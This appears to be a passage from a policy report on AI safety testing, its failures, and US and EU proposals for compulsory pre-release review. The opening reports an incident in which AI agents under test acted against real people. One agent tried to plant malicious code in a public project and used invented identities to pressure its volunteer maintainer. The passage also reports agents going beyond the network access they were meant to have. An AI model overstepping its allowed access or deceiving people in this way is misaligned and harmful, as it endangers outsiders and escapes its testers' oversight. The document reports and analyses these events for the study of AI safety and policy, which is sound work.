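The incident described in AISI's *Incident Report* supports Anthropic's view. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents acted against real people or organisations. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

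AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, but it had not told them what else they were allowed to do online. Its monitoring was not designed to track the tests in real time. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible without going outside the simulation. That mistake does not fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

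Since then, AISI has required staff to justify internet access for a test instead of allowing it by default. It is also adding checks that each task has a proper solution and monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic has set requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, and has hired METR to investigate independently. OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests. Irregular has set up an internal team to challenge its security assumptions and plans to publish a paper on good practice. A critic named Woodward objected in The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

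These changes reduce the danger but can't remove human error. Mathur reports that AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but another setup error gave the models more access to the simulated network than intended. This time the activity stayed inside the simulation. Tighter isolation may also make a model look less capable than it is, because real attackers use the internet.

Testers are a target for thieves because they may have access to unreleased models. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models, and in May had probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. It considered both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

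### What a clean result means

If a model does something dangerous in one run out of ten, testers still have about a 4% chance of seeing nothing dangerous in 30 runs. So 30 clean runs are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 10%, but very weak evidence that it is below 1%. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with similar confidence, testers would need about 30,000 clean runs.

Even 30,000 runs would only be evidence about that version of the model, with those tools, that budget and those tasks. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal behaviour as serious as that in the break-ins. The company had never run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has now added such a test and expects other gaps remain.

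A clean result therefore means only that these testers found no danger under these conditions, and the model may still be dangerous. In December 2025 the British government announced that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, an agent in one of AISI's tests invented people to deceive a real software developer.

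## Proposals to make testing stronger or compulsory

American and British officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and the developer can release the model whatever the officials find. Proposals to change this range in strength from public pledges to keeping a model off the market until a government agency has reviewed it.

### The White House accord and other pledges

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a one-page document with four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and after release, and to stop the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor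 each check that these controls work, and both report to an independent committee of the company's board.

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord includes Meta, which was not among the five developers in CAISI's testing agreements, but leaves out Microsoft, which was.

The auditor has a narrower job than a government tester. It assesses whether a company's controls work, so a company could pass without any outsider measuring how much its model would help an attacker. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six different auditors and get results that nobody can compare. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the accord is not legally binding.

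So far the companies have mostly agreed to deadlines. On 3 December they met administration officials and agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the meeting, adds that they will coordinate through the industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

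That coordination carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring warn that competitors who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a law set the standards, rivals would have less need to agree on them. The accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

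In September Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators. Evaluators who stay for months could follow a model through development, which testers can't do in a few days. They might also grow close to the staff, and they would still depend on the company for access. The pledge will be most useful if the evaluators can publish their disagreements without the company's permission, as METR did in its second review for Anthropic.

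In an executive order on 2 June, Trump had already told agencies to design a voluntary testing scheme. Developers could use it to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly rules out using the scheme to require a licence or advance approval for new models.

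### What existing laws require

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, though developers can do much of this testing themselves. They must also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. It covers chemical, biological and cyber risks, and developers who sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or no qualified evaluator is available.

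The duties in the Act bind developers whether or not they sign the voluntary code. The European Commission can demand information, carry out its own evaluation, fine a developer or restrict a model's sale in the EU. A bad test result can therefore have legal consequences under the Act, unlike one from UK AISI.

American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have outsiders test their models. Illinois goes further by requiring annual safety audits from 2028. In October 2026, California adopted laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which could help with the shortage of common standards.

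Disclosure can improve testing, because outsiders can hold a company to a plan it has published, but it doesn't give them access to the model. Annual audits may be too infrequent. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so an auditor who came once a year could easily miss the whole period when a model was the company's best.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, but its members have proposed several kinds of compulsory review. Anthropic has drafted its own proposal.

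| Proposal | Who would test | Who would see the findings | What could follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private organisations, alongside the developer | The Commerce Department would oversee the system, and developers would publish information about their models | Federal action, mainly once a catastrophe is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Commerce, within 72 hours, if the evaluators find an imminent risk | A federal judge could suspend the model |
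| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA | The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | An Energy Department programme | The department, with yearly reports to Congress | No release until the developer complied with the programme |

The FRONTIER Act has received the most attention. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with other members of Congress in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main duties for developers as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier requirements for larger developers. The bill would also create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, according to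 CFO Dive.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill because it sets adequate reduction of catastrophic risk as the standard without fixing a test method in law. Competing organisations could improve their methods, and the government could take away the licence of any whose work proved unreliable. Fathom's main criticism is that the government needs more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) calls the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but predicts that it will not entirely satisfy either safety advocates or technology companies.

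Much of the opposition to the wider package that included these rules concerned state laws. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would bring the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since worked on a version that would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to it as of 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

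Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to block a model. The government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The list omits chemical weapons, although Anthropic's own thresholds cover them.

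The word "imminent" in the draft may matter more than the numbers, because a test can show that a model would help an attacker but can rarely show that an attack is about to happen. Even GPT-6 Astra's takeover of AISI's hardest cyber range might not meet the standard. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The NSA would have 30 days to examine whether a model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend that by another 30. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace the government. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect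 companies if the NSA delayed a decision, but if the NSA had too few staff, models would be released unexamined.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the oldest of these bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in 2025. The Energy Department would run the tests, and developers could have to hand over code, training data and model weights, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. Senator Maria Cantwell also wants the federal government and its national laboratories to lead testing, the Senate Commerce Committee reports. This would put testing close to expertise in weapons science, for which CAISI has had to rely on other agencies.

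A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security act after a danger appears, by ordering a company to slow or shut down a system that could cause catastrophic harm. The government can apparently already force a halt in some circumstances, since CNA reports that it made Anthropic suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. A statute could at least specify in advance what evidence justifies such an order and how a company can challenge it.

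### Senator Hassan and the new Congress

Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO's covert test of chatbots, will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027. One of her first hearings will cover AI risks, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that she has raised the possibility of compulsory testing before release. She earlier helped introduce legislation on extreme risks from AI, including chemical, biological and cyber attacks, according to the Office of Sen. Hassan.

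The GAO result supports only some kinds of compulsory testing. Its investigators got past the safeguards of chatbots already on sale. A review that measured only what a model could do with its safeguards off would have missed this problem. Hassan's case is stronger for a rule that also requires testers to attack the version customers will use and to test again after release.

Democrats will have majorities in both chambers, by 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate according to Lau and colleagues, and voters told pollsters that AI mattered to them. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down, so a compulsory scheme will need either his signature or many Republican votes. Some Republicans are interested. A new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican co-chair,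 and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, announced another plan with a Republican sponsor.

### Triggers agreed in advance

Most of these bills say who should test a model but are vaguer about which results should lead to action. Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, thinks governments should decide that first. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 influenza infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. His team had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. Surveillance data showed no unusual rise in cases, so he advised against alerting the president.

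Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, proposes three similar triggers for AI and pairs each with an action:

- Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. Independent evaluators should then red-team models before release.
- Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. Biological design tools should then carry watermarks and other means of tracing their output.
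- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous biological work requires. DNA suppliers, remotely operated laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers should then screen more.

He criticises the White House accord because companies still decide for themselves when a risk is serious enough to act on.

Panjabi's idea would prevent some of the arguments that follow when a developer says it "cannot rule out" a danger, and would stop a company from changing its definition after seeing the results. But his triggers need numbers. UK AISI has said that novices succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks with AI's help, and people could dispute whether this meets his first trigger. A repeat of the Active Site trial could provide a clearer test. Officials might agree, for example, to act if 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the result that forecasters thought would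 roughly double the risk.

Some of the actions also have to come before their triggers, because they help detect those triggers. A supplier can't easily tell that a sequence came from AI unless the design tool marked it, and red-teaming is one way to discover that novices have become more capable. Panjabi's triggers would therefore work better as reasons to tighten measures already in place than as reasons to begin them.

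### Objections to compulsory testing

The most common objection is that reviews would delay releases. A full 60-day review would use up about 30% to 50% of the four-to-seven-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones on cyber tasks, and companies would earn nothing from a finished model while they waited. But the delay would apply to every covered American developer, so it would not favour one over another, and reviewers could start while the company was still doing its own tests. Even a 30-day review would give testers about ten times the 72 hours that Irregular describes. A stronger form of the objection is that a slow review would keep a good model from defenders. One possible answer is the June order's plan to share models with trusted partners before release, which could give banks and hospitals early access while the public waited.

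Another worry is that large companies will capture the system. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest, and it is one, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act's threat to withdraw licences would help, but only after bad work was discovered. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and let the government assign the evaluators, so that they could not choose lenient ones.

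Capture can also happen through the rules themselves. Large companies can afford audits that would ruin a small rival, which is a good reason to scale duties to a developer's size. A federal law written with industry's help could also replace stricter state laws. Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there is a strong federal law. Its draft would override some state laws, so its position is consistent only if the draft counts as strong.

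Compulsory testing would also give thieves more targets like METR, because more agencies and contractors would hold unreleased models or lists of their weaknesses. A bill that lets agencies demand the weights themselves would increase this danger more than one that has testers work on the developer's computers. Publishing results is less of a problem. MeriTalk reports that the GAO published its findings but withheld the prompts that got past the safeguards. Testers could do the same for models.

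The effect of a testing law on academic research depends on which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act concentrates on the largest developers, so most university groups would be exempt from its main requirements. This avoids a heavy burden on research but also leaves out most biological design tools. In *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, Chaudhry and Klein (2024) called for restrictions on releasing the weights of any model, specialised or general, that could help discover dangerous toxins. They were also among the early advocates of compulsory testing specifically for chemical weapons. A rule that broad would apply to many small laboratories, which would need free or cheap testing to comply.

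The hardest objection to answer is that foreign rivals won't take part. American law can't make a Chinese company submit a model for testing before it publishes the weights, and attackers already use Chinese models. A separate bill from Gottheimer would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices, which might protect agencies but wouldn't stop attackers from using the models. Still, the most capable models have come from American companies, so testing them gives early warning of abilities that will probably become freely available months later. The benefit is mostly this warning, and it depends on someone using the time to prepare.

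### Testing as one layer of several

Two strategies from August 2026 treat testing as one part of a larger defence against biological attacks. RAND's strategy sets out nine measures against disasters at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) says these measures limit access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter people from trying. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, previously worked at NIST building up the government's capacity to test models, and she argues that no single measure is "bulletproof".

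*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, divides biodefense into five parts: prevention, detection, attribution, readiness and response, and resilience. It places model safety under prevention, together with controls on biological data, design tools, DNA orders and laboratories. The other four parts assume that prevention has failed or might fail.

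| Layer | What it can do if testing misses a danger | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to models and data | Keeps an undiscovered ability from people without approval | Approved users may misuse it, and thieves may steal their logins |
| Screening of DNA and other materials | Stops someone with a good plan from getting what it requires, whichever model they used | Some suppliers do not screen |
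| Disease surveillance | Finds an outbreak while it is small | Acts only after people are infected |
| Attribution | Helps identify the attacker, which may discourage states and organised groups | Unlikely to deter someone who expects to die |
| Response and resilience | Reduces deaths with protective equipment, treatment and vaccines | Vaccines take time to make and distribute |

Early detection helps a lot against a disease that spreads. If each infected person infects two others, officials who notice an outbreak in the fifth round of infection face 32 new cases, compared with 1,024 in the tenth. They can respond without knowing whether AI was involved or which company's test failed.

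To reduce the burden on open science, Guerra would let legitimate researchers use the most sensitive data while keeping it from everyone else. She points out that biologists share data freely because they work to make discoveries and save lives, and still wants large public projects to produce more of it. Tiered access would keep most of the benefit of open sharing, but somebody has to decide who is legitimate, and scientists in poor countries may find it harder to prove that they are.

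Model safeguards and DNA screening are not fully independent defences. Suppose each misses one attacker in five. If the failures are unrelated, one attacker in 25 gets past both. But an AI agent that advises an attacker might also help disguise the DNA order, as SecureBio's screening test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests. In the worst case, everyone who got past the safeguards would also get past the screening, and the figure would stay at one in five. Testers can check whether a model weakens the defences meant to stop attackers its own safeguards miss.

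*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026) suggests starting with practical measures, including filters on biological design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and checks of a design's records before anyone makes the DNA. Many of these measures would be useful even if Congress never made testing compulsory.

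These strategies concern biology and apply only partly to chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Surveillance for outbreaks is little help against a chemical weapon, so controls on the purchase of materials matter more. In cybersecurity, the equivalent defences are quick patching, network monitoring and backups. Gottheimer calls for compulsory reviews and also for more staff and money for CISA, which helps water systems, hospitals and local governments defend themselves. A hospital with old software may need that help sooner than a review of the next model, because attackers can already use current models.
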